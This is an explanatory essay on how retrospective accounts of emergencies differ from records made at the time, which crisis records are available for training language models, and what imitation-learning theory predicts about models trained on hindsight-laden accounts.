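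History Lab's *Machine Made History* describes an earlier experiment that compared events directly, using some of the same cables. Statisticians at Columbia University searched 1.7 million cables from 1973 to 1977 for sustained bursts of traffic on a country or subject. Before showing their results to Daniel Sargent, a historian of the period, they asked him to list its ten most important events. He chose to rank events by what they led to. Three subjects appear on both lists: the Middle East war of October 1973, the Panama Canal treaties and President Carter's human rights policy. The fall of South Vietnam ranked fourth by traffic but is not among Sargent's ten. His list includes the fall of China's "Gang of Four" in 1976, part of a power struggle that he thought had "barely registered with Americans at the time". Even so, Sargent was relieved that the two lists did not differ more.

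### How one alarm in a hundred becomes one in three

A cable that looked urgent but came to nothing is like a false alarm. An invented example shows how leaving most false alarms out of accounts affects a reader.

Suppose a warning system raises 1,000 alarms and 10 of them are real. The *base rate*, which is how often something happens among all comparable cases, is one in a hundred. Later accounts mention all 10 real alarms, because harm followed, and 20 of the 990 false ones, perhaps because somebody panicked. A reader of every account learns of 30 alarms, 10 of them real, and concludes that one alarm in three is real, even though the accounts contain nothing false.

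The size of the error depends on how much likelier a real alarm is to get into print. If accounts mention a share *a* of the real alarms and a share *b* of the false ones, then

apparent odds = true odds × *a*/*b*

Here the true odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 99. All the real alarms appear in the later accounts, so *a* is 1, and *b* is 20/990, or about one in fifty. Multiplying 1/99 by *a*/*b*, which is 49.5, gives odds of 1 to 2, so one in three of the alarms in the accounts is real.

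The formula does not depend on how much someone reads, so ten more histories of the same 30 alarms would leave the reader's error unchanged and probably make the reader more confident. Someone who knew *b* could correct for it, but *b* depends on the total number of false alarms, which the accounts omit. The error can also go the other way. If writers found false alarms more entertaining than real ones, readers would think real alarms rarer than they are, so a learner cannot assume that every published rate is too high.

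### Four alarms out of thousands

Checking the example against a real system requires a log that includes uneventful cases. The United States kept part of such a log for its missile-warning system. After two false alerts in June 1980, a Senate committee chairman asked two colleagues, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. They reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) how often officers had met to assess a signal.

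| Type of conference, 1979 to mid-1980 | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine, usually about a harmless heat source or a change to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Called to evaluate a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, which brings in more senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack, which brings in the president | 0 |

None of the four threat assessments was prompted by an actual attack. In October 1979 a radar picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. In November somebody accidentally fed simulated data into the live computers, which then showed a mass attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one looked unusual. On 3 June a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s in a message reporting the number of incoming missiles.

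On 3 June, bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes the command posts concluded that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing and different posts were receiving different numbers. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after the commander of NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

Later writers have returned to the November and June alarms. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* retells both, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how President Carter's national security adviser was about to telephone him when he learned that the warning was false. The Archive, which collects declassified documents, also published records of these incidents that the public had never seen. A declassified memo in its collection mentions a false warning on 28 May 1980 that stayed on a display at Strategic Air Command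 for six seconds. Nobody took any alert action, so later writers have little to describe.

Before June 1980, nobody recorded the occasions when the system's own computers or communications equipment produced false data, so even the official log was incomplete. NORAD's spokesmen thought such errors might happen two or three times a year.

These figures come from a single system over eighteen months and do not measure how much anyone wrote about each alarm. Unlike in the invented example, no alarm was real, so leaving out the routine ones could not make attacks look more common. But a reader who knows only the famous alarms may think that false alarms were rare and usually sent crews running to their aircraft, when officers routinely assessed signals and dismissed them. Hart and Goldwater's report is also a retrospective account, but it avoids giving this impression because it includes routine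 cases as well as dramatic ones.

### Disasters that did not happen

A warning that works well enough may leave no event to describe, unlike a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Grabo notes in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings can go unnoticed even inside the government, because people can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. "A non-event attracts no attention," she writes. Many of the successful warnings that do get noticed are kept secret.

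Even a complete log could record some correct warnings as false alarms. Wohlstetter observed that intelligence predictions rest on moves that an enemy can almost always reverse. If a country detects preparations for an attack and puts its forces on alert, the enemy may call off the attack, and the alarm then looks false. If this happened in some of the 990 false alarms in the example, the true base rate would be higher than one in a hundred, and neither the accounts nor the log would show it.

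Successful surprise attacks usually produce many studies and committee reports, according to Air University's review of Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). The book tries to correct for this by comparing intelligence failures with successes. Dahl came to doubt the usual explanation, that warnings get lost in noise or that officials fail to connect them. He concluded that precise, tactical information about the attack itself matters more than better analysis or more imagination.

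Dahl may be wrong about that, but his method exposes a weakness in studying only failures. Wohlstetter showed that irrelevant signals surrounded the relevant ones before Pearl Harbor. If officials who prevented an attack faced just as many irrelevant signals, then those signals can't explain why some officials failed and others succeeded. Only accounts of prevented attacks could show how many those officials faced.

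## Which records made during emergencies can AI developers train on?

A complete log of warnings, including the ones that came to nothing, would correct many of the errors that later accounts cause. The argument about hindsight is based on the assumption that language models have been trained on few such logs, but nobody appears to have measured this. Measuring it would require finding out when each training document was written and whether the event it describes had ended by then. Outsiders can't do this because the leading AI companies don't publish their training data. The next best check is to examine each kind of record separately.

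A great deal of text written during emergencies is public, but most of what comes out quickly was written for the public. The messages and conversations in which people decided what to do usually come out years later, if at all.

| Record | Amount | Delay before release | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) daily reports on COVID-19 | 209 reports, January to August 2020 | Same day | Free to read; WHO's usual licence excludes commercial reuse |
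| US incident status forms (ICS-209), mostly on wildfires | 124,411 forms on 25,083 incidents, 1999–2014 | Daily summaries at once, the forms in a later archive | Free |
| Posts on X, formerly Twitter | Hundreds of millions a day | Seconds | Paid in bulk; X forbids outside developers to train large models on them |
| US cockpit voice transcripts | Usually up to the last two hours of a flight | Months or more | Free, but only the parts relevant to an accident |
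| Emails of the energy company Enron | About 500,000 messages from some 150 people | About two years | Free |
| Transcripts of Federal Reserve policy meetings | Eight regular meetings a year, plus emergency ones | About five years | Free |
| US State Department cables, 1973–79 | About two million | About three decades | Free |

### Records published within hours or days

News reports probably make up the largest share of these records. A journalist who wrote about COVID-19 in March 2020 did not know how the pandemic would end, so the article is a record made at the time. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away copies of billions of web pages, has collected news separately since 2016, and many training collections draw on its archives. Any count of these records that left out news would be far too low.

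Official bulletins are fewer but easier to date. On 5 January 2020, WHO published a notice about 44 patients in the Chinese city of Wuhan with pneumonia of unknown cause. WHO passed on the Chinese investigators' preliminary finding of no significant spread between people and advised against restricting travel or trade with China. The notice is still online with its original wording. WHO began publishing daily situation reports on 21 January, and the first listed 282 confirmed cases in four countries. ReliefWeb, a website run by the United Nations' humanitarian office, holds hundreds of thousands of reports on other disasters, many of them issued in numbered series during the disaster.

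An AI trained on such a series could learn how estimates change from day to day, but much less about why anyone acted on them. An agency's staff agree on the wording of a bulletin before publishing it, and their earlier disagreements rarely appear in it.

The US wildfire forms come closer to recording decisions. Incident managers fill in an ICS-209 repeatedly during a large fire, recording its size, the crews assigned to it and the buildings at risk. The form also has spaces for a forecast of the fire's behavior over the next 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours, and later forms on the same fire show whether the forecast was right. St. Denis and colleagues turned the public archive into a dataset in 2020. It averages about five forms per incident and includes fires that went out without doing much harm, which histories tend to skip. It covers only incidents big enough to require a form, so it leaves out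 the small fires that crews put out in an afternoon.

Social media posts show what people outside the agencies saw and feared. In 2025 X changed its terms to stop outside developers from training large models on its posts, but xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is under the same ownership, has trained on them. Academic collections can be incomplete, because for years Twitter required researchers to share posts as lists of identification numbers, and anyone who later rebuilt a collection from its list could not recover posts that users had since deleted. A rumour deleted after an hour would be missing, even though people may have acted on it.

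### Records released after years

Cockpit recordings capture people making decisions, which bulletins seldom do. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release the audio, but the board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese over New York in January 2009. In the transcript, the captain considers returning to LaGuardia, then asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. A little over two minutes after the collision, he tells the controller "we're gonna be in the Hudson". Someone who knows only that everybody survived the landing on the river can easily miss how long the other options stayed open. But these transcripts exist because something went wrong. Recordings of flights on which the crew dealt with a warning and landed normally are seldom published, and the recorder soon records over them.

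The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes nearly verbatim transcripts of the meetings at which its policy committee sets interest rates. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the committee voted unanimously to leave its main rate at 2 per cent. Several members were still worried about inflation. Three weeks later the committee made an emergency cut of half a percentage point. The public could not read the September discussion until 2014, after many histories of the crisis had come out, but a developer training a model today has access to both the transcript and the histories.

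The prospect of publication can also change what people say. Until 1993, most committee members did not know the Fed was keeping verbatim transcripts. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared meetings before and after that date and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Requiring records to be published may therefore make them less informative.

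The diplomatic cables that Risi and colleagues studied became public after about thirty years. Enron's emails became public much sooner, because the federal energy regulator published them in 2003 as part of its investigation of the company. They cover California's electricity crisis of 2000–01 and Enron's own collapse, and include a good deal of personal conversation.

Language models have been trained on the Enron emails. In 2020 Gao and colleagues at EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, published *The Pile*, a training collection of about 825 gibibytes, and listed its contents. The Enron emails took up 0.88 gibibytes, roughly a tenth of one per cent. English Wikipedia took up 6.38, so the mailboxes of some 150 people at one company came to about a seventh of the size of the encyclopedia, which gives some idea of how much text organisations produce and never publish. The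 Pile also contained 5.5 gibibytes of chat logs in which users of the Ubuntu operating system helped one another with faulty computers. Few of those faults were emergencies, but people were working on them without knowing the cause. Records made at the time are common for technical problems of this sort.

### Records that stay closed

US government secrets normally become eligible for automatic declassification after 25 years, with exceptions for subjects such as intelligence sources and weapons. Leaks sometimes make them public sooner. WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, obtained about 250,000 State Department cables and began releasing them in 2010, when some were less than a year old. A cautious company might decline to train on leaked secrets even if they are on the web, so models may not have learned from them.

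Companies usually keep their incident logs private and publish an explanation once service is back. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted data from the wrong server while trying to fix a database problem, and the staff then discovered that one backup method after another had failed. They shared their working notes in a public document during the recovery, which they also streamed on YouTube. The notes include repairs that staff tried without knowing whether they would work. Few companies have copied the practice, because such notes embarrass staff and can help attackers or opposing lawyers.

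In the United States, some states treat recordings of emergency calls as public records, while others keep them confidential. In 2006, after a lawsuit by *The New York Times*, New York City released recordings of calls from people trapped in the World Trade Center, but cut out the callers' voices to protect their families. Listeners can hear the operators' advice but not the situations callers described. The callers' side would be more useful than the operators' for teaching an AI how a decision follows from what someone knew.

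Hospitals produce notes at nearly every step of a patient's treatment, and privacy law keeps almost all of them closed. The main exceptions are research databases such as MIMIC, which holds records from a Boston hospital with names and other identifying details removed. Researchers must complete data protection training and sign an agreement to use it. Some tests of language models rely on it. The text in the current version, MIMIC-IV, consists of about 332,000 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports. A doctor writes a discharge summary at the end of a hospital stay, usually knowing the diagnosis and how the treatment went, so it is a retrospective account. An older version, MIMIC-III, also has notes that nurses and physicians wrote during the stay.

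### Conversations and deleted messages

People make many of their decisions in an emergency by talking, and most of what they say is never recorded. Even when it is, the recording may be lost. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, but nobody switched off the cockpit recorder in time, and it recorded over the sound of the emergency within two hours. The United States has since decided to require recorders that hold 25 hours.

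Officials now type much of what they once said in corridors, but messaging apps may not make records of emergencies easier to obtain. Heather Hallett, chair of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, demanded the WhatsApp messages of ministers and advisers. The government went to court to avoid handing over unredacted copies of some of them, and lost in July 2023.

Some of the messages were lost. Technicians could not recover about 5,000 from the phone of Boris Johnson, then the prime minister. They dated from the end of January to June 2020, the period in which he ordered the first lockdown. Johnson denied deleting them and suggested that resetting the phone might have been the cause. Rishi Sunak, then the finance minister, said that he had changed phones several times and no longer had his messages. In Scotland, Nicola Sturgeon, the first minister, accepted that she had deleted messages and said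 that the official record contained anything important. Jason Leitch, Scotland's national clinical director, had told colleagues in one chat that deleting his WhatsApp messages was "a pre-bed ritual".

The loss was smaller than these cases suggest. Everyone in a group chat has a copy, so the inquiry recovered many exchanges from other people's phones. It also had private notes that Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in the evenings and said he never meant to publish. The inquiry put hundreds of pages of blunt, worried and sometimes mistaken messages on its website. They became public about three years after the events, in extracts that lawyers chose for their relevance to questions asked in hindsight. A developer can train a model on these extracts, but not on an ordinary week of the same chats.

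### An encyclopedia article about an earthquake in progress

Text can also be written in public during an emergency and then be replaced by later text. A magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the Tōhoku region of Japan on 11 March 2011, and Wikipedia editors started an English article on it within about an hour. The official figures kept changing. The US Geological Survey first put the magnitude at 7.9, then raised it to 8.8, 8.9 and finally 9.0. Japanese authorities rated the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant a 4 on the seven-point international scale on 12 March, a 5 on 18 March and a 7 on 12 April.

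Wikipedia editors replaced old figures as new ones came in. The version history that von der Beck used also shows when editors made each change, and Wikipedia keeps the pages where they argue over what to include. Keegan, Gergle and Contractor used these records to reconstruct the editors' work in *Hot off the Wiki* (2011). Anyone can download the complete history, which for English Wikipedia takes up many terabytes once decompressed.

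Developers generally don't train on earlier versions of Wikipedia articles. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, offers a file with only the current version of each article, which is much smaller than the full edit history, and training collections normally start from that file. Meta, for example, trained its first LLaMA model on copies of Wikipedia from the summer of 2022, which contain articles about the events of 2011 as they stood about eleven years later.

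In pretraining, a version of the article from 12 March would train a model to predict a magnitude of 8.9 and text by people who did not know whether the reactors would hold, whereas the current version trains it to predict 9.0 and a finished sequence of explosions and evacuations. The current article mentions the earlier magnitudes in a single sentence, but it no longer contains the many pages written when the wrong number was the best estimate anybody had.

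Old versions of pages do sometimes get into training data. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) tested which month's version of Wikipedia articles language models predicted best. That version was often much older than the *training cutoff* stated by the developers, the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. One reason was that Common Crawl's newer collections include many older copies of pages. This weakens the claim that models see only the latest text, but it does little to recover text from the first days of an emergency, because a copy made three years after an earthquake is as retrospective as one made ten years after. Common Crawl's main collections also skip from 2010 to 2012, so they have no copy of the article on the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake from the week of the disaster. Coverage of the pandemic is far better because Common Crawl was copying pages almost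 every month by 2020.

### What happens to a public record before training

A developer who downloads a public record may still filter out most of it. Raffel and colleagues at Google, who built the widely used C4 collection from Common Crawl in 2019, deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and every page with fewer than three sentences. This removed menus and other unwanted text, as intended, but it would also have removed a fire service's log written in lines like this invented one: "1442 E12 o/s, 2 sty res, smk showing, 360 neg". The line, which has no full stop, means that at 14:42 Engine 12 arrived at a two-storey house with visible smoke, and that a walk around the building turned up nothing more.

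More recent filters select pages by their content. For *FineWeb-Edu*, released in 2024, the AI company Hugging Face had a language model rate pages for educational value, trained a smaller classifier on the ratings, and kept about 1.3 trillion word-pieces out of roughly 15 trillion. Judging by how the filter works, a clear explanation of why a dam failed seems more likely to pass than the hourly readings from the night it failed, but nobody seems to have tested this on crisis records. Models trained on the selected text did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so developers have a good reason to keep filtering.

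Some content is also lost because of the records' format. Transcripts and situation reports are mostly PDF files, some of them scans, and software that converts them to plain text can scramble tables so that a casualty figure ends up beside the wrong town. For years Common Crawl also cut off files at about one megabyte, but Hugging Face researchers fetched many of those files again for *FinePDFs*, a collection of some 475 million documents released in 2025. The wildfire forms are in a database, so a developer who wanted them as text would have to write software to turn each row into sentences.

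Missing context is harder to repair. WikiLeaks published more than half a million pager messages sent in the United States around 11 September 2001. Back, Küfner and Egloff counted the emotional words in them and reported in 2010 that anger had risen steeply throughout the day. Cynthia Pury then found that much of the rise came from thousands of nearly identical messages that a computer had sent to a single pager, reporting that a machine needed restarting and labelling the fault "CRITICAL". The counting software treated "critical" as an angry word. The messages were authentic, exactly timed and complete, but researchers still misread them because nothing in the archive explained what they were for. A language model trained on the same archive would lack that explanation too.

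### The Pentagon's plan to train models on secrets

Some models may gain access to the largest closed archive of emergencies, the Pentagon's classified data. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on this data. Models already in use on secret networks could only read classified documents and answer questions about them, whereas training would change the models themselves. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a model would be trained on the data in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon intended to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite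 images.

The secret material could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, many of which officers write before they know how an operation will turn out. Classified archives also hold some of the successful warnings that, as Grabo noted, seldom become public. They are one of the few sources large enough to test whether hindsight in the training data harms a model's judgement.

The Pentagon's public steps since then have mostly concerned where it uses models. On 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies to put their systems on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Oracle soon became the eighth, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that all eight had approval for networks that handle secret data and for a more restricted level above that. By September, a senior official told reporters, about 90 per cent of the classified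 work that had relied on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Vincent also describes "government-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. This shows that companies are adapting models for the military, but not that they used classified information to do it.

A presidential memorandum in June came closer to the March plan. It told national security agencies to adapt commercial technology for their missions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It also called for high-security computing facilities and for agencies to exchange data and models, as CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* explains. Training on classified records would require both, but agencies could share data for years without letting a company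 train on it. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that such training has begun, though it might have begun in secret.

Another project, a pilot programme the Pentagon launched in October, could eventually matter more to everyone else. It uses AI to manage classified information, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The memo behind it blames outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying documents for "dysfunction" in the department. The software could speed up declassification, so that records that now wait decades reach the public sooner, but it could equally help officials find more to withhold.

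Training AI models on classified military records would not help the public. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* reports that the resulting models would be separate versions for military use. A health ministry or a power company would still be using models that were not trained on those records.

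## What should a learner get wrong if it has seen only accounts written afterwards?

The most useful theory for predicting such a learner's mistakes comes from *imitation learning*, which means training a system to reproduce the actions in recorded examples. Researchers have worked out what happens when whoever supplied the examples knew something the learner can't see. Crisis accounts differ slightly, because often only the writer, not the decision-maker, knew the truth, but much of the mathematics still applies.

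### Two different probabilities

Let *s* be the true state of an emergency, such as whether a building has a gas leak. Let *e* be the evidence people had at the time and *a* the action they took. A good log contains *e* and *a*, so a learner can use logs to estimate P(*a* | *e*), the probability that people take an action given the evidence. An account written afterwards reports *a* with *s* and often leaves out much of *e*, so a learner can use accounts to estimate P(*a* | *s*), the probability that people take an action given what was really happening.

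In the next emergency, the learner has *e* but not *s*. If P(*a* | *s*) is all it knows about how to act, it has to estimate how likely each state is and take an average:

copied P(*a* | *e*) = Σₛ P(*a* | *s*) × P(*s* | *e*)

This generally differs from the P(*a* | *e*) in the logs. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that averages of this kind are the best that pure copying can achieve. When a student program copies a teacher program that sees more, even perfect training leaves the student with the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the situations that look the same to the student. They call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and this average the *imitation gap*. It disappears only if the teacher would do the same thing in all of those situations. According to *RAIL* (2026), the gap remains even when the student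 can ask the same teacher what to do in situations that the student's own actions have led to.

### A gas leak that nobody inspects

Suppose someone reports a smell of gas, and 30 per cent of such reports turn out to be real leaks. Evacuating when there is no leak loses 10 points, and so does staying when there is one. (In reality, staying during a leak would be far worse, but equal penalties keep the arithmetic simple.) Someone can also inspect the building first, which loses 1 point and shows for certain whether there is a leak. In the accounts, people evacuated whenever there was a leak and stayed whenever there was not, and no account mentions an inspection.

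A learner that copies these frequencies without seeing whether there is a leak evacuates 30 per cent of the time in either case. It evacuates needlessly with probability 0.3 × 0.7 and stays during a leak with probability 0.7 × 0.3, so it chooses wrongly 42 per cent of the time.

| Way of deciding | Chance of a wrong choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always evacuate | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| Copy the frequencies in the accounts | 0.42 | 4.2 |
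| Always stay | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Inspect, then choose | 0 | 1.0 |

The copier does worse than someone who has read nothing and always stays. Of the 4.2 it loses, 1.2 comes from choosing at random. A system that always gave its most likely answer would avoid that part of the loss, because it would always stay. It would still lose 2 more than someone who inspects, and no way of choosing between evacuating and staying can remove that difference.

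Inspecting would be a waste if only one report in a hundred were real, as with the alarms in the earlier invented example, because always staying would lose just 0.1 on average. The accounts hide the option to inspect, and whether that matters depends on how uncertain the situation is and how much is lost by checking.

Real accounts also include people who got it wrong, like the crew of the Vincennes. Suppose a fire crew carries a gas detector that sounds in 90 per cent of real leaks and 20 per cent of false reports, and the crew evacuates exactly when it sounds. The crew loses 1.7 on average. Accounts that leave out the detector show evacuations in 90 per cent of leaks and 20 per cent of other cases. Suppose a learner trained on these accounts has the same detector and correctly judges how likely a leak is after each reading. If it copies the evacuation rates in the accounts, it evacuates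 only 66 per cent of the time when the detector sounds and 24 per cent of the time when it is silent. It loses 3.4 on average, twice as much as the crew.

### Steps that make sense only before the truth is known

*Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) describes a robot that must find the door in a dark room with a light switch. The best plan is to turn on the light and then go to the door. But during training, the robot copies a guide that already knows where the door is. The guide goes straight there without touching the switch, so the robot learns to search in the dark.

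*Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* (2017) proves that copying an all-knowing guide amounts to picking one possible world at random, weighted by current beliefs, and acting as if it were the real one. In the gas example, the learner assumes a leak 30 per cent of the time and no leak the rest of the time, so it never sees a reason to pay for an inspection. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the same weakness in a popular method that chooses each option in proportion to the chance that it is the best. In its example, one action immediately reveals which of the other options gives the highest reward, but never gives the highest reward itself. The method therefore never selects that action and has to try the others one by one.

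Reversible steps can drop out of accounts for the same reason. In the gas example, another choice could be to move everyone next to the exits, which loses 2 whether or not there is a leak. If there is no time to inspect, this is the best choice, since staying loses 3 on average and evacuating loses 7. But someone who knew the truth would never choose it, because they could lose nothing by evacuating if there was a leak and staying if there wasn't, and a writer looking back might call it dithering.

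The missing option can be much better than the ones the learner copies. Weihs and colleagues imagine four doors. Opening the first earns 1 point and requires a fixed code, which a student can learn by trial and error. The other three need no code. One of them earns 2 points and the other two lose 2 points each, and the good door changes every time. A teacher that knows the good door opens it at once. A student that copies the teacher without knowing which door is good picks one of those three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average, whereas using the code would have earned it 1 point.

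If the teacher's extra knowledge causes the trouble, hiding some of it should help. In a simulated search task, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned better from teachers whose view was closer to their own. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), demonstrators used a robot to fit pegs into holes without seeing the shape of the hole, or played a maze game with part of the view hidden. These demonstrators explored more, and systems that copied them did better on unfamiliar tasks. Hiding too much, though, can leave a demonstrator moving almost at random. The writer of a ship's log is in much the same position as these demonstrators, so there is a good theoretical reason to expect an AI to learn something from logs that it wouldn't learn from histories.

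### When a guess becomes evidence

When a language model writes, the text it predicts from includes its own earlier words. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, showed how this can turn a guess into false certainty. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that don't include this knowledge. In the recordings, the box that the expert opens always contains the prize:

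P(prize | the expert opened box 1) = 1

When the model has to choose for itself, it can only pick a box at random, so its chance is lower:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

Here "do" marks an action that the model chose without knowing where the prize was. A model that confuses the two predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it has picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. In the gas example, the learner chooses at random to evacuate, but once it has written "evacuate the building", a real leak is the most likely continuation, based on the accounts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a more everyday example, in which a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote it.

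Contrary evidence may not correct the mistake. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested learners on a game with five levers, one of them correct, and unreliable feedback after every pull. The learners had recordings of an expert who knew the correct lever and usually pulled it. In some versions of the game, a learner that only copied the recordings picked a lever at random and was still pulling it after 2,000 rounds of feedback, so it was right one time in five. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. In other versions the same kind of learner matched the expert, and it did so across a wider range of feedback when the expert made more mistakes. If that carries over to text, histories that include people's errors should do less harm than histories of people who were right from the start.

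### Copying the people who succeeded

Selecting stories by their results causes a separate problem. Suppose a bold action yields 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2, while a cautious one always yields 5. If people write up only the best results, every story is true and describes a bold action that yielded 10. A learner that copies the stories will get 2 on average, when the cautious action would have given it 5.

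Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated this with systems that learn which actions go with a desired result. In their gambling game, one action always earned 1 point. Another, the gamble, sometimes earned 1 point but lost 2.5 on average. The gamble was taken in a third of the recorded games that ended with 1 point. A system that aims for 1 point by copying those games therefore gambles a third of the time and averages (1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1), or about −0.17. More data would not change this. In their test, such a system averaged −0.02, while two methods that estimate average results earned 1.0.

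Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that copying successful decisions never makes decisions worse on average, provided that "success" reflects what the decision-maker values. Suppose half the people in the bold-or-cautious example choose each action, so that they earn 3.5 on average. If the number of stories were proportional to what people gained, five-sevenths would be about caution, and a learner that copied the two actions in those proportions would earn about 4.1. Copying does harm when the threshold for success is so high that only lucky gambles pass it. In Russo's example with 100 options, raising the threshold helped at first, but past a certain point it favoured volatile options with poor averages.

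Crisis histories probably fall between these cases. Historians favour events with large consequences. That is a high threshold, but disasters meet it too, so readers also learn about bold actions that failed. Copying can reduce exploration among people too. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) describes simulated communities of scientists in which copying unreliable signs of success undermined the search for better theories.

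Accounts can also make a learner too cautious. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues invented, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most of those who started with a diamond later chose a heart and lost. A model that copies the winners therefore usually starts with a heart, although it could always win by playing three diamonds. Similarly, a model that has read about many ambitious plans that people botched might avoid one that it could carry out.

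### Four predicted errors

The theory gives no single prediction about boldness, but it does suggest four more specific errors.

| Predicted error | What it would look like in the gas example | Why accounts could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information-seeking | Giving an order without asking for a detector reading | The writer already knows the answer, so the check may drop out of the story |
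| Overconfidence | Stating flatly that there is a leak | Accounts state the truth without doubt, and the learner's own choice looks like evidence |
| Few reversible steps | Never suggesting that people wait by the exits | With hindsight, a full commitment one way or the other would have been better |
| Slow revision | Still assuming a leak after two clean readings | The action and the truth agree throughout the story |

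Nobody appears to have tested these predictions by training one language model on histories and an otherwise identical one on logs. The closest experiments use *self-distillation*, in which one copy of a language model teaches another. The teacher copy gets extra information, such as the solution to a problem, and the student copy learns to match the teacher's output without that information.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared how a model worked through 100 maths problems with and without the full solution in view. Answers written without it contained an average of 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", while those written with it contained 8.8 and were about a seventh as long. The researchers then trained the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. Its score on a hard mathematics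 contest fell from 54.8 to 20.2 per cent after training on answers written with the solution in view, but only to 51.0 per cent after training on the others. This is the closest parallel to learning from hindsight, because both sets of answers were correct and differed in whether the model had seen the solution when writing them. The difference in length may also have mattered, since the short answers gave the model less practice at long reasoning.

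Expressions of doubt seem to be useful in themselves. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers told models to leave out any doubts, without showing them the solutions, then trained the models on their own correct answers. On the same contest, which has only 30 questions, one model's score fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent (two questions) and another's from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent (four questions).

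The evidence on overconfidence is mixed. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that a student learns the teacher's certainty without the teacher's evidence. After one form of this training, a model's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 90 to 97 per cent. But its accuracy rose from 31 to 49 per cent, so its overconfidence, the gap between the two, fell from 59 to 48 percentage points.

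*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) predicts that learning from a better-informed teacher can even make a student less certain. This differs from what Zhang and colleagues found because the training rules differ. The rule they studied mainly penalises answers that the teacher would be unlikely to give, which pushes the student to settle on one answer. The other rule penalises the student for assigning too little probability to answers that the teacher might give, which pushes it to spread probability across several.

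Pretraining works like the second rule, so a model trained on many accounts should give some probability to "there was a leak" and some to "there was no leak". But neither sentence expresses any doubt, so a user who asks once could get a confident answer and would see the model's uncertainty only by asking many times and comparing the answers. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. It shows that a student copies intact whatever the teacher does regardless of the evidence, and averages whatever the teacher does in response to evidence that the student can't make out.

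Dai and colleagues also provide the best test of information-seeking. They studied models that answer questions about fine details in pictures. The student model saw the whole picture, while its teacher saw an enlarged view of the part that mattered. Before this training, the model used its zoom tool on every question. Afterwards, four published versions used it on between 7 and 59 per cent of questions. They also answered yes to false claims about the pictures 14 to 28 percentage points more often. They could still find the right area when the researchers forced them to zoom, so they had lost the habit of zooming but not the ability. One of the four still scored higher on ordinary picture tests than a model trained with rewards on the same data, so a developer who looked only at those scores could easily miss the problem.

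These experiments concern pictures, maths and science questions, and the teacher's extra information was not the outcome of a crisis. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that the same extra information harms models built to reason at length but helps models trained to follow instructions. It attributes the harm to the kind of information rather than to the method.

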